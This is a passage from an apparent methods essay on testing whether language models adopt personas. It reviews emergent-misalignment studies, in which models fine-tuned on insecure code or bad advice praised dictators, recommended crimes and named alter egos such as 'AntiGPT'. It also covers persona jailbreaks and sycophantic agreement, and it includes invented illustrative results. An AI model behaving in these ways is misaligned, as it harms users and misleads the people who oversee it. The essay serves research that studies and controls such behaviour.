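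The experimenter could then add the gardener's r while the prompt quotes the trader as Smith, much as Li and colleagues put a model's internal mark for its own messages into a user's message. If the model took more coin flips with r and the quotation together, but not with r alone or with a random direction of the same length, then r would be making the model treat quoted views as its own. This test uses no vector for recklessness, so a vector's reckless topic or tone couldn't explain the result.

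## Fine-tuning: when a lasting change is called a new persona

A steering vector affects a model only while the experimenter is adding it, but fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so its effects last. A model fine-tuned on a reckless trader's answers might accept more coin-flip bets in every later conversation, and it would be natural to say that it had become the trader. When the training examples don't describe anyone, as is often the case, researchers infer the persona from the same behaviour that it is supposed to explain.

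"Persona" can also mean just a consistent pattern of behaviour, such as "unsafe". Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* and measure a persona by how often a judge model finds the pattern in a model's responses. They trained five models on unsafe medical advice. After a standard transformation of the percentages, the rate of unsafe answers on medical questions predicted the rate on do-it-yourself questions very well (R² = 0.97). When they trained only the last three layers, the behaviour spread less to other topics at the same rate of unsafe medical answers. These results are useful for understanding how behaviour spreads, but they don't require the model to have adopted anyone's standpoint.

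### Insecure code and the legitimate-purpose control

Emergent misalignment is the best-known case of such spreading. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and that the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about other topics. Misaligned answers made up 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

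Betley and colleagues used two controls. Training on secure code didn't produce broad misalignment, so fine-tuning on code in general isn't the cause. The legitimate-purpose control used the same insecure code, but the user asked for it as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

This second control keeps the assistant's code and changes the request. If the content of the code alone caused the effect, it should have appeared in both cases. The persona explanation fits better, because an assistant that slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably careless or malicious, while one that supplies them for a class is being helpful.

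However, the new request changes more than the assistant's apparent character. The assistant now does what the user asked, so the training no longer works against its habit of serving the user. The code also becomes less surprising, which may leave the model with less to learn. The model could also learn to associate bad behaviour with the words "security course", which don't appear in the test questions. Nadaf cites work by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in which common remedies for emergent misalignment hid it behind contextual triggers of this kind. Adding a mention of a security course to the control model's test questions would check for this.

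Nadaf looked for the effect of the request at the very first step of training, in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For questions unrelated to code, Nadaf paired a misaligned answer with an aligned one of similar length and calculated the margin

M = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

In 69% of the question groups, the first training step on insecure code raised M more than the first step on the same code framed as educational. The difference was only about 7% of the increase the two had in common. Harmless chat data raised M slightly more than insecure code did, so most of the increase has nothing to do with bad intent.

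Full training didn't reproduce the original contrast in this model. A judge labelled 1.8% to 5.2% of answers misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The control that best supports the persona explanation may therefore work only in some models.

In another test, which partly addresses the problem of surprise, Nadaf added a sentence to the training prompt that made the bad behaviour expected. This reduced the first training step's push towards misalignment, and a scrambled sentence of the same length had about a tenth of the effect. The added sentence also changed the step's direction, so it did more than weaken learning. Nadaf didn't check whether the difference lasted to the end of training.

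### A feature called a toxic persona

The main evidence from a model's internals comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on synthetic answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. In every field, training on incorrect answers caused broad misalignment, while training on correct answers to the same kinds of questions did not.

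They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. From the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most, they picked the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment through steering. Adding the strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its activation also perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones.

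Their explanation goes as follows:

1. During pre-training, the model learns many personas, some of them bad.
2. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens whatever makes those answers more likely, and a bad persona does.
3. The persona comes with many other behaviours, so the model misbehaves on unrelated questions as well.

Wang and colleagues tested the second step directly. Adding the feature to the original model made the incorrect answers more likely in every advice dataset and the correct answers less likely in almost all of them. They also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score for each answer. A score carries far less information than a written example, so it seems more likely that the training strengthened something the model already had than that it taught the model a whole character.

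Some of the models trained this way named alternative personas in their written reasoning, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy" persona. This is the study's most direct sign that training changed who the model takes itself to be. But these names are also common in text about getting chatbots to misbehave, so a model could produce them because training made it more likely to write that kind of text.

### What activates the feature

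To find out what the feature represents, Wang and colleagues looked at the texts that activate it most. They describe the top texts from an open pre-training dataset as quotes from morally questionable characters. In one of their three examples, German airmen of the Second World War laugh about firing at mansions. Another is a mock-patriotic history of Texas that celebrates forced labour by prisoners. The third, a news report on an award for sexist remarks, quotes a slogan that makes light of rape.

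A quotation has a speaker, a subject and a tone, and the feature could represent any of these. The news report mentions the slogan without endorsing it, so the feature can activate even when the author of the text isn't toxic. This fits both the content explanation, in which the feature represents cruel or offensive material whoever says it, and the persona explanation, because predicting a quoted person's words probably requires some representation of that person. As with the vectors built from text about Alex, steering doesn't show which explanation is correct.

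The best evidence that the feature represents a speaker comes from jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. When a random persona jailbreak is compared with a random jailbreak of another kind, the feature is more active on the persona jailbreak about 93% of the time. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the feature represents a character with consistent traits. However, they counted only detailed, transgressive personas, and such prompts probably contain more descriptions of ruthless behaviour. Better controls would be an equally detailed description of a patient gardener, and the ruthless description quoted as someone else's words.

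The feature can also be active without the behaviour. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment. Different features also led to different kinds of harm. For example, the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors. None of the fine-tuned models showed a pattern of misbehaviour matching a single feature, which makes it doubtful that they had all switched to one toxic character.

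### Human-written documents and synthetic answers

If fine-tuning strengthens a persona learned from the web, training on the relevant web pages might do the same. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this on open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers 16.67% to 35.00% of the time, compared with at most 0.42% after training on good advice.

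They also found features that induced misalignment when used for steering. One feature in Gemma 3, which is active when a user tries to turn the assistant "evil", raised the rate to 62.08%. As a control, they steered with 50 random features per model, drawn from those that fine-tuning had increased most. These almost never caused coherent misalignment in the three models tested, so the effect isn't a general result of steering with features that fine-tuning has strengthened.

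Next, they ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated each of 23 features that induced misalignment. The top documents included fan pages about villains, accounts of domination and cynical opinion pieces. For three of the features, they made three kinds of training data from the top documents:

- raw documents, as answers to the request "Tell me about this"
- cleaned-up documents, with a fitting user request added and web clutter removed, but the original content and tone kept
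- synthetic pairs, in which GPT-4o-mini wrote a new request and answer inspired by a document

The raw documents worked worst and often made the model write like a web page. The table compares the other two kinds at the same size (1,000 pairs) and learning rate (10⁻⁴). The last column is calculated from the other two columns.

| Model and training data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers | Misaligned share of coherent answers |
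|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, cleaned-up documents | 4.58% | 32.08% | 6.7% |
| Gemma 3, synthetic pairs | 10.42% | 9.58% | 11.5% |
| Gemma 2, cleaned-up documents | 2.29% | 73.33% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2, synthetic pairs | 6.25% | 16.25% | 7.5% |

Vetter and colleagues conclude that human-written documents don't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but that synthetic pairs made from the same content do. Pairs made from Gemma 3's documents also caused it in Gemma 2, which reached 10.83% misalignment with only 5.00% of answers incoherent.

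The contrast is less clear in the last column. An incoherent answer can't count as misaligned, so a model that mostly writes nonsense will have a low rate whatever its character. Among coherent answers, the advantage of the synthetic pairs remains in Gemma 3 but disappears in Gemma 2. Few of Gemma 2's answers were coherent after training on the documents, so its 8.6% is a very rough estimate. A lower learning rate kept Gemma 3 more coherent, but then even the synthetic pairs produced only 2.08% misaligned answers.

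A control with random documents shows that the subject matter contributed to the misalignment. Training on synthetic pairs based on random web pages, at the same learning rate as in the table, gave a misalignment rate of 3.96% in Gemma 3 and 3.75% in Gemma 2. Those rates are lower than for the villain-related pages but much higher than after training on good advice, so turning documents into synthetic pairs also seems to add some misalignment.

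Both kinds of text sat in the assistant's turn, so the comparison doesn't test whether the speaker matters. The texts differed in form, since one kind was a web page and the other a direct answer. The answers were also in a model's own style, which a model can probably learn with less disruption, and they may have differed in length. The content may have changed too. A fan page describes a villain in the third person, but a model asked to write an answer based on it could easily have produced villainous advice in the assistant's own voice instead of a description of the villain.

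Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the question-and-answer form isn't enough. They trained GPT-4o on human-written answers, some with natural mistakes in mathematics or vulnerable code. The toxic persona feature was not very active in the resulting models, and misalignment rose and fell with incoherence. When they excluded versions with too many incoherent answers, less than 1% of answers were misaligned. Training on answers that GPT-4o had minimally reworded reduced both incoherence and misalignment. But an honest mistake in mathematics is much less malicious than a villain's speech, so the study doesn't show what human-written malicious advice would do in the same format.

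### Style and persona subspaces

A synthetic answer may have the right style without implying a bad author, so it matters whether a model represents a persona differently from a style. Nadaf tried to separate the two representations in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning. The model generated an answer under a neutral prompt and then processed that answer twice, once after a prompt about "a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance" and once after a prompt about a cautious, helpful writer. The answer's tokens were identical both times, so any difference in their activations came from the prompt.

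Nadaf repeated this with 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four domains: medicine, finance, sport and code. In each domain, the four main directions of difference form a persona subspace. Nadaf built style subspaces in the same way from contrasts such as formal and casual, and topic subspaces from different subject framings. The overlap between two subspaces is

overlap = (cos² θ₁ + cos² θ₂ + … + cos² θₖ) / k

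where the θs are the angles between matched directions and k is their number. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random subspaces of this size would have an overlap of 0.0008.

| Contrast | Average overlap between domains | Overlap of its shared core with the persona core |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.513 | |
| Style | 0.801 | 0.182 |
| Topic | 0.455 | 0.097 |

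By the first measure, the persona subspaces are much more alike than chance would predict, but the style subspaces are even more alike. Comparing persona only with random subspaces would have missed this. Nadaf argues that the comparison with style is unfair, because formal writing looks much the same in medicine and in code. The second measure therefore combines the four domains into a shared core of eight directions for each contrast and calculates how much of the persona core lies inside the other cores. About 82% of the persona core lies outside the style core, which met a standard Nadaf had set in advance.

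This is decent evidence that the persona core isn't just the register of the text. But the study doesn't report how much two persona cores built from different descriptions would overlap. If that figure were also around 0.2, an overlap of 0.182 with style would be weak evidence that the core is distinct from style. The prompts also differ in content, since only one mentions reckless and harmful guidance. A closer control would use the same words about someone other than the speaker, for example as a line the speaker had read in a novel.

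Nadaf also tested whether the subspace affects behaviour. Removing it from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding it to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers without any fine-tuning, while a random vector of the same length produced none. These are large effects, and Nadaf fixed the subspace before running these tests. But removing the style core, or a core built from harmful content with no speaker, would have been a stricter control than removing a random subspace.

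Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained on: its score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention may have removed the ability to represent a bad character, or any character, rather than something specific to misalignment. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by about a third, so the subspace seems more important for learning the behaviour than for showing it afterwards.

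### Damage instead of a switch

The persona explanation assumes that fine-tuning changes which character the assistant is, while the model can still represent many others. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to represent characters and keep them apart. They tested three versions each of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B: the original, one fine-tuned on insecure code and one fine-tuned on secure code. Each version played 100 personas, such as a tour guide in the Himalayas, and as each persona answered 30 questions about morality ten times, on a scale from 0 to 5.

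After training on insecure code, the models chose more extreme answers. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at 0 or 5 rose from 19% to 73%, but training on secure code also raised it to 48%. Answers also became less repeatable, with Costa and Vicente's measure of stability (the inverse of the average spread between repeats) falling by an average of 75% with insecure code and 60% with secure code. Much of the apparent damage therefore comes from fine-tuning itself, and a study without the secure-code control would have greatly overstated the effect of insecure code.

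The two kinds of training were easier to tell apart on a personality questionnaire. GPT-4o chose the ends of the scale for 29.8% of answers before fine-tuning, 60.4% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 27.1% after fine-tuning on secure code. A general loss of ability probably doesn't explain this, because the models had no detectable loss of general knowledge and GPT-4o could still follow simple instructions to answer with a number.

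Costa and Vicente also found that after Qwen3 was trained on insecure code, its activations for 1,000 persona prompts varied along fewer directions. The effect was clearest in the final layer, where the number of effective directions fell by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points more than with secure code. Averaged over all layers, the difference from secure code was only about half a percentage point. Each condition had only one training run.

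The questionnaire results don't fit a simple switch to a toxic character. When the original models played toxic personas, they gave low ratings to care and fairness, but most models trained on insecure code gave high ratings to nearly everything when answering as themselves. Damage to the models' ability to represent characters should make personas harder to tell apart, but the average answers of different personas moved further apart, which Costa and Vicente attribute to the more extreme ratings. An assistant that could still represent characters might produce the same pattern if it were sarcastic or careless and played every role as a caricature.

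A switch explains the speed of recovery more easily than damage does. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. Within 35 steps, its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice, from an unrelated field, reduced the score to 0.5%. If the insecure code had badly damaged the model's representations of characters, a small amount of unrelated good advice would probably not have repaired them. But this score measures the assistant's own answers. Repeating the 100-persona questionnaire on the recovered model would show whether its other characters had recovered too. Costa and Vicente say that a switch and damage can occur together, and neither study rules that out.

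### The same text in three places

The experiments so far vary the content of the training text, who wrote it and how the user asked for it. To test whether the effect depends on the assistant being the speaker, researchers could train copies of one model on identical harmful text, placed in the assistant's turn, the user's turn or a plain document with no chat formatting.

| Explanation | Assistant's turn | User's turn | Plain document |
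|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's character has changed | Broad misalignment | Little or none | Little or none |
| Harmful content has become more likely from any speaker | Broad misalignment | Broad misalignment, perhaps weaker | Broad misalignment, perhaps weaker |
| Fine-tuning has damaged the model in general | Similar change with harmless text | Similar change with harmless text | Similar change with harmless text |

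Vetter and colleagues trained their baseline models only on the assistant's tokens. A model trained that way would never learn to produce text in the user's turn, so an absence of misalignment there would be uninformative. For this comparison, the researchers would need to train all three versions on the same tokens and check that they had learned them about equally well. They would also need to compare versions with similar rates of incoherence, since the human-written documents caused so much of it.

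Each version would need a harmless control matched in length and style, as secure code was for insecure code. The version with harmful text in the assistant's turn would serve as the positive control. If it didn't produce broad misalignment, the other two versions would be uninformative.

Some spread from the user's turn to the assistant wouldn't refute the persona explanation. In Marks and colleagues' coin-flip experiment, the assistant's preferences affected text written in the user's voice, and the user's text could also affect the assistant. The size of the difference between the two turns' effects would therefore be more informative than whether the user's version had any effect.

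Moving text between turns also changes the tokens around it and how unusual the text is for the model. A fourth version could avoid this by keeping the harmful text in the assistant's turn but having the assistant quote it as Smith's words. If the model became misaligned when the assistant gave the advice itself, but much less so when the assistant quoted Smith, the text's location couldn't explain the difference. The legitimate-purpose control would still be useful, because a quotation, like a request for teaching material, gives the assistant an innocent reason to write the words.

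## Building a set of controls that separates the explanations

An experiment needs several controls because no single one rules out every alternative to the explanation that the model adopted the persona. For example, presenting the trader's words as a quotation from Smith can't rule out instruction-following or prediction.

### Eight conditions for one question

The treatment is the passage "I am a reckless trader. I love big swings. I hate leaving money idle", introduced as a description of the model. The test question is whether to take £50 for certain or a coin flip for £110. The middle columns compare each condition with the treatment.

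| Condition | Keeps | Removes | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text | The question | The whole passage | None by itself, but it gives the raw shift |
| Unrelated prose | Length | The speaker, the vocabulary and any hint | General disturbance |
| Scrambled persona text | Length and individual words | Sentences, and so most of the meaning | Content, as far as single words carry it |
| Quoted persona (Smith's words) | All the sentences | Their application to the model, and most of the implied request | Content |
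| Persona attributed to the user | All the sentences, and an owner in the conversation | Their application to the model | Adapting to the user's tastes |
| Prediction ("What would Smith choose?") | All the sentences, and the need to work out the trader's choice | The model's own choice | Prediction about a character |
| Impersonal rule ("Prefer the riskier option") | What the passage implies for this choice | The speaker and the description | Instruction-following |
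| Adoption | Everything | Nothing | This is the treatment |

Every condition should keep the same default system prompt, since removing it can itself change a model's choices. Scrambled text needs caution because it is strange as well as meaningless, and may disrupt a model's behaviour more than fluent prose does. In a steering study, null directions replace the unrelated prose.

The model answers a different question in the prediction condition, so subtracting that condition's result from the treatment's makes little sense. Checking whether the two agree question by question is more useful, though refusals can distort that check. In the survey experiment by Wedgwood and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a usable answer to 86.1% of the persona prompts but only 79.0% of the prediction prompts, so the two averages would be based on partly different sets of questions.

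The rule condition is the hardest to get right, because a rule such as "prefer the riskier option" may affect the model's behaviour more strongly than the description does. One solution is to ask several people to read the description and write down the rule they think it implies, and then to test the model with each version.

### A worked example

Here is an invented set of results:

| Condition | Share of coin flips |
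|---|---|
| No text | 20% |
| Unrelated prose | 24% |
| Quoted persona | 33% |
| Impersonal rule | 41% |
| Adoption | 45% |

The raw shift is 25 percentage points. The adoption contrast is 12 points with the quotation as the control and 4 points with the rule.

It is tempting to divide the 25 points among the explanations, with 4 for disturbance, 9 for content, 8 for instruction-following and 4 for adoption. But the shares change if the quotation and the rule swap places:

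| Order | Steps |
|---|---|
| No text, prose, quotation, rule, adoption | +4, +9, +8, +4 |
| No text, prose, rule, quotation, adoption | +4, +17, −8, +12 |

Both rows add up to 25, but adoption gets 4 points in one and 12 in the other. The shares would make sense only if each condition contained everything in the previous one plus one new ingredient, but moving from the rule to the quotation adds Smith's words and removes the rule.

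Neither 12 nor 4 points is a reliable estimate of the effect of adoption. The 12 points also include any effect of instruction-following. The 4 points could underestimate adoption if the explicit rule has a stronger effect than the implied request, or overestimate it because the treatment also contains the trader's vocabulary.

### Running every combination

A factorial design avoids the chain by testing every combination of the factors. The trader experiment has three factors:

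- content: the trader's sentences, or equally long sentences about a patient gardener
- speaker: the passage describes the model, or it describes Smith
- instruction: the rule "prefer the riskier option" follows the passage, or it doesn't

The eight combinations might give these shares of coin flips, again invented:

| | Gardener, Smith | Gardener, model | Trader, Smith | Trader, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
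| No rule | 24% | 26% | 33% | 45% |
| Rule | 41% | 42% | 43% | 46% |

*Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a review of the methods literature, distinguishes main effects from separate effects, which are the effects of one factor at a fixed level of another. With Smith as the speaker, the trader's sentences have a separate effect of 9 points without the rule and 2 points with it. Their main effect is the average, 5.5 points, and the interaction is the difference, −7 points. The effect measured in a chain therefore depends on the order, since it is 9 points if the sentences are added before the rule and 2 points if they are added after it.

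If the model adopts the persona, the trader's sentences should have a larger effect when they describe the model than when they describe Smith. Without the rule, changing the speaker from Smith to the model adds 12 points with the trader's sentences and 2 with the gardener's. The difference between these effects, an interaction of 10 points, is a better estimate of adoption than the 12-point contrast, because simply describing the model as someone accounts for 2 points.

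With the rule, the same interaction is only 2 points. Perhaps the persona worked mainly as an instruction, which the explicit rule made redundant. But 46% may also be close to the largest share of coin flips the model will take under any prompt, which would leave little room for the persona to have an effect.

A single summary of the interactions can hide this pattern. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which crossed output format, persona and urgency in 27 combinations, measures how far the full combination departs from the sum of the single effects:

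I = Y_actual − (Y_base + Δ_f + Δ_p + Δ_u)

In the trader example, the sum is 24 + 9 + 2 + 17 = 52 and the actual share is 46, so I is −6. The −6 includes a positive 10-point interaction between content and speaker, the one that matters for adoption.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found large interactions in a factorial experiment. One test was a version of Solomon Asch's conformity study, in which the model answers an easy question after five scripted participants give the same wrong answer. The prompt either named the experiment or called it a routine task. The task was either the textbook one, comparing lines, or an invented one with the same structure.

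When the prompt named the experiment but gave no persona, Llama 3.3 70B followed the group in 0.4% of textbook trials. Describing the model as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony raised this rate to 46.2%, but with the same description the rate in the invented task was only 3.8%. A study that used only the textbook task would have reported a strong persona effect, even though much of that effect may depend on recalling a famous experiment. Because the persona sentence comes close to telling the model to agree with the group, Bose treats the results as effects of an instruction.

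Naming the experiment could also have a large effect without any persona. In gpt-oss-120B, it raised conformity from 0% to 83.3% in the textbook task. A prompt that mentions a study of risk-taking could distort the coin-flip experiment in the same way.

### Why more samples can't replace more wordings

An experimenter can test a condition only through particular sentences. Suppose equally good wordings of the trader persona differ in their effects by a standard deviation of 6 points. With V wordings and R samples of each, the standard error of the average is

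SE = √(σ_w²/V + p(1 − p)/(VR))

where σ_w is the standard deviation between wordings and p is the share of coin flips. Extra samples shrink only the second term. For p = 45%:

| Wordings | Samples of each | Total samples | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 7.8 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 6.0 points |
| 9 | 100 | 900 | 2.6 points |
| 9 | 10,000 | 90,000 | 2.0 points |

If we ignore sampling noise, the standard error is 6 points with one wording and 2 points with nine. If two conditions each use their own nine wordings, the contrast between them has a standard error of √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 points and a 95% interval of about ±5.5 points. That is enough to distinguish a contrast of 12 points from zero, but not one of 4. Detecting a true 4-point contrast 80% of the time would take about 36 wordings per condition.

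Using the same wordings in both conditions makes the comparison more precise, because a vivid description is probably vivid whoever it describes. If the two rates correlate at 0.8 across wordings, nine wordings give an interval of about ±2.5 points for the difference. The trader's sentences can describe either the model or Smith unchanged, so they are easy to pair in the contrast with the quotation. The rule uses different words, so pairing helps least with the 4-point contrast, where precision matters most.

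Adding samples can narrow a 95% interval around the wrong value, as Messing (2026) showed in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, using a simulation based on chatbot comparisons. The simulation compared the results from one automated judge and one prompt with the average over three judges and five prompts. Once the sample reached 2,000 comparisons, the 95% intervals from the single setup contained that average only 78% of the time.

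Psychologists call this mistake the fixed-effect fallacy. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) applies the idea to studies that take one answer per prompt and so mistake random variation between answers for an effect of the prompt. Experimenters therefore need several wordings and several answers to each. The answers should also come from separate conversations. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) collected 19,200 responses, but each conversation produced four of them, so there were only 4,800 independent conversations.

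Six points is an assumption that a small pilot can replace with a measurement. In Messing's analysis of safety ratings, prompt wording contributed less than 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of judges contributed 43.8%. The wordings must also set the same task. One of Messing's prompts for a multiple-choice exam left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers were cut off. Including that prompt would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

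Wordings can also be too alike. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) repeated its main comparisons with three versions of a persona, but all three contain the words "You are a native [language] speaker". Having more than one author write the versions helps avoid this. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two models rewrite consumer complaints in 36 social styles, varying the writer's apparent age, location, education and status. Those two models and a third system then decided what remedy each complaint deserved. In the third system's decisions, systematic differences between the two rewriting models accounted for 47% of the variance between versions of the same complaint, while style effects that appeared with both rewriting models accounted for 1.6%.

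### Checking the manipulation and the measure

A manipulation check tests whether the model interpreted the condition as intended. For the trader, the experimenter can ask whom the passage describes, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the question can't influence the choice. If the model often identifies itself as the person described in Smith's passage, the quotation is a poor control and needs rewording. Dropping only the trials that fail the check would be a mistake, because the remaining trials might then differ in kind between conditions.

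The main positive control is an order to take the coin flip every time, which serves the same purpose as the answer key in *The Quine Test*. If the share stays near 46% even under that order, the small interaction under the rule provides little evidence about adoption. The prediction condition is a useful second control. If the model predicts that Smith would take the coin flip, it has understood the passage, so inattention can't explain a weak effect of the quotation.

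Priest's positive controls added facts to the complaints, such as a documented bank error. Across the three systems, the effect of changing the facts was 49 to 387 times the largest effect of style, so the small style effects weren't due to general insensitivity. A measure that detects such a large change could still miss a subtle one, so the trader experiment should also include a weak instruction, such as "lean slightly towards risk".

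### Showing that there is no difference

If the adoption condition and the rule don't differ significantly, they may be equivalent, or the experiment may be too imprecise to separate them. An equivalence test can distinguish these cases. The experimenter decides in advance on a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and concludes that the conditions are equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies within it.

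With nine unpaired wordings, the 4-point contrast has a 90% interval from −0.7 to 8.7. The interval includes zero and extends past 5, so we can't conclude that the contrast differs from zero or that it is within 5 points of zero. If the true difference were zero, about 25 wordings per condition would give an 80% chance of showing that it is within 5 points of zero.

A difference can also be both real and negligible. In Priest's study, GPT-4o-mini awarded money more often to complaints written in a college-educated style, by 0.47 points (95% interval 0.08 to 0.83). That interval excludes zero but lies within a margin of 1 point. Priest chose the margin after seeing the results, and so treats it only as a benchmark.

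Noise can make two conditions look equivalent. *JudgeSense* (2026) measured how much less often an automated judge agrees with itself when a prompt is paraphrased than when it is repeated exactly. One judge disagreed with itself on more than a fifth of identical prompts, and such noise pulls the measured effect of paraphrasing towards zero. An equivalence result therefore needs a positive control to show that the test can detect a real difference.

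### Choices to make before seeing the results

A researcher with all the results from the worked example could defend reporting a persona effect of 25, 12 or 4 points. Preregistering the main contrast, the wordings, the equivalence margin and the treatment of refusals prevents that choice. Messing cites Baumann and colleagues (2025), who showed that choosing the right combination of model and prompt could reverse the sign of 68% of significant effects in studies that use language models to label text.

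Priest tested the main hypotheses once, on 1,000 complaints that no model had rewritten or scored, and 9 of 12 predicted differences appeared. A persona study can do the same with behaviours by developing the passages on coin flips and then testing them once on other decisions, preferably ones that the passages don't mention. Salomon and colleagues took this approach with their librarian, whose biography contains nothing about how to handle a coding task.

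The best held-out behaviours are those where the character and the rule lead to different choices. The passage could add that the trader has never forgiven his brother for losing his savings, and the test could ask whether to make the brother a risky but profitable loan. Following the rule "prefer the riskier option" would mean making the loan, while the trader would presumably refuse. If the model refused much more often when the passage described the model than when it described Smith, the model couldn't simply be following a rule about risk. It might still be following a broader request to act like the trader.

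Written answers, unlike coin flips, usually need a judge. The judge shouldn't see the prompt or know the condition, and the experimenter should remove phrases from the answers that reveal it, such as "as a trader". The main analysis shouldn't adjust for response length, because length is a mediator.

Judges need positive controls too. In Priest, two models that had not seen the decisions checked the rewrites for changes to any fact that could affect the remedy. They flagged 98% and 99% of test complaints that contained deliberate changes. But they flagged 3.3% and 11.7% of the ordinary rewrites, and agreed on which ones only slightly more often than chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A judge that catches obvious changes may therefore be unreliable on subtle ones.

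### A 13-condition study of user profiles

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) uses 13 conditions to study how information about a user affects sycophancy, defined as agreeing when the context calls for correction. The profiles describe the user, not the model, so the study doesn't test persona adoption. But like a persona study, it had to separate the effect of a particular identity from the effects of other text.

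They gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written to tempt the model into agreeing with a particular synthetic person. The system prompt contained a one-paragraph profile of that person, a profile of a very different person, or no profile. Some conditions also put a conversation of about 32,000 tokens before the message. The table shows changes in the rate of inappropriate agreement, in percentage points:

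| Earlier conversation | Change from baseline, no profile | Further change with the matching profile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (baseline) | +7.0 |
| Mathematics, science and coding | −1.5 | +3.9 |
| The same person's | +1.7 | +1.8 |
| A different person's | +2.2 | +2.8 |
| About 50% the same person's, the rest technical | +2.6 | +1.8 |
| About 10% the same person's, the rest technical | +2.4 | +2.0 |

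The profile of a different person, tested only without a conversation, changed the rate by 0.35 points (95% interval −0.08 to 0.77). Of the 26 planned contrasts, 24 were significant after correction for multiple tests.

Here the order of the steps changes the sign of the conversation's effect. Adding the person's conversation to the baseline raises agreement by 1.7 points, and then adding the profile raises it by another 1.8. In the opposite order, the profile raises agreement by 7.0 points and the conversation then lowers it by 3.4. The total is about 3.5 points either way.

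Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a long conversation may dilute the profile's influence, or that personal information in the conversation may make the profile redundant. The technical conversation contained no personal information but still cut the profile's effect from 7.0 to 3.9 points, so redundancy can't be the whole explanation.

The length control put the same technical conversation before all 3,298 messages, so the narrow interval around its effect (−1.8 to −1.1) reflects variation between messages but not between conversations. A different technical conversation might have had a different effect, which would change every comparison with this control.

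The different person's profile isn't a neutral control either, because the researchers chose someone as unlike the first person as possible in age, occupation, politics and other respects. If any profile encourages agreement but an opposite one also discourages it, the two effects could cancel. The average also hides variation between models. With the different person's profile, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 24.3% to 27.3%, while the average for the other 13 models barely moved, from 21.4% to 21.5%.

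The effect of the matching profile could come from its content. Because each message was written for a particular person, that person's profile may make the message's claim seem more plausible. The study has no condition that presents the same profile as a description of someone else, such as the user's colleague, so it can't separate the effect of the profile's words from that of applying them to the user.

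Each message in the study was meant to use one of seven persuasion tactics, such as flattery, but in a sample of 210, two automated judges agreed that the intended tactic was dominant in only 23.3%. The researchers therefore don't treat the tactics as separate causes. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded every model, including itself, and the researchers found no significant difference when they tested for favouritism. But the baseline interval ran from −6.9 to +12.6 points, so considerable bias remains possible. A constant bias would cancel out in comparisons between two conditions for the same model.

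### If perfect matching is impossible

A critic could object that a quotation can never match an adopted persona. "I love big swings" is a claim about the model in one condition and about Smith in the other, so changing the speaker also changes the meaning. The quotation also drops the implied request to act like the trader, and the prompt may give no clear reason for mentioning Smith.

The critic is right that the 12-point contrast can't be a pure effect of ownership. Adoption means that the model responds differently because the passage applies to the model, so the experiment is meant to test that part of the change in meaning. But changing the owner also changes other things, such as the passage's relevance and the request it implies. The experimenter can vary these separately, for example by telling the model that the passage describes it but isn't a request to behave in any particular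 way. The gardener passage also helps, because its owner changes in the same way but it implies nothing about risk.

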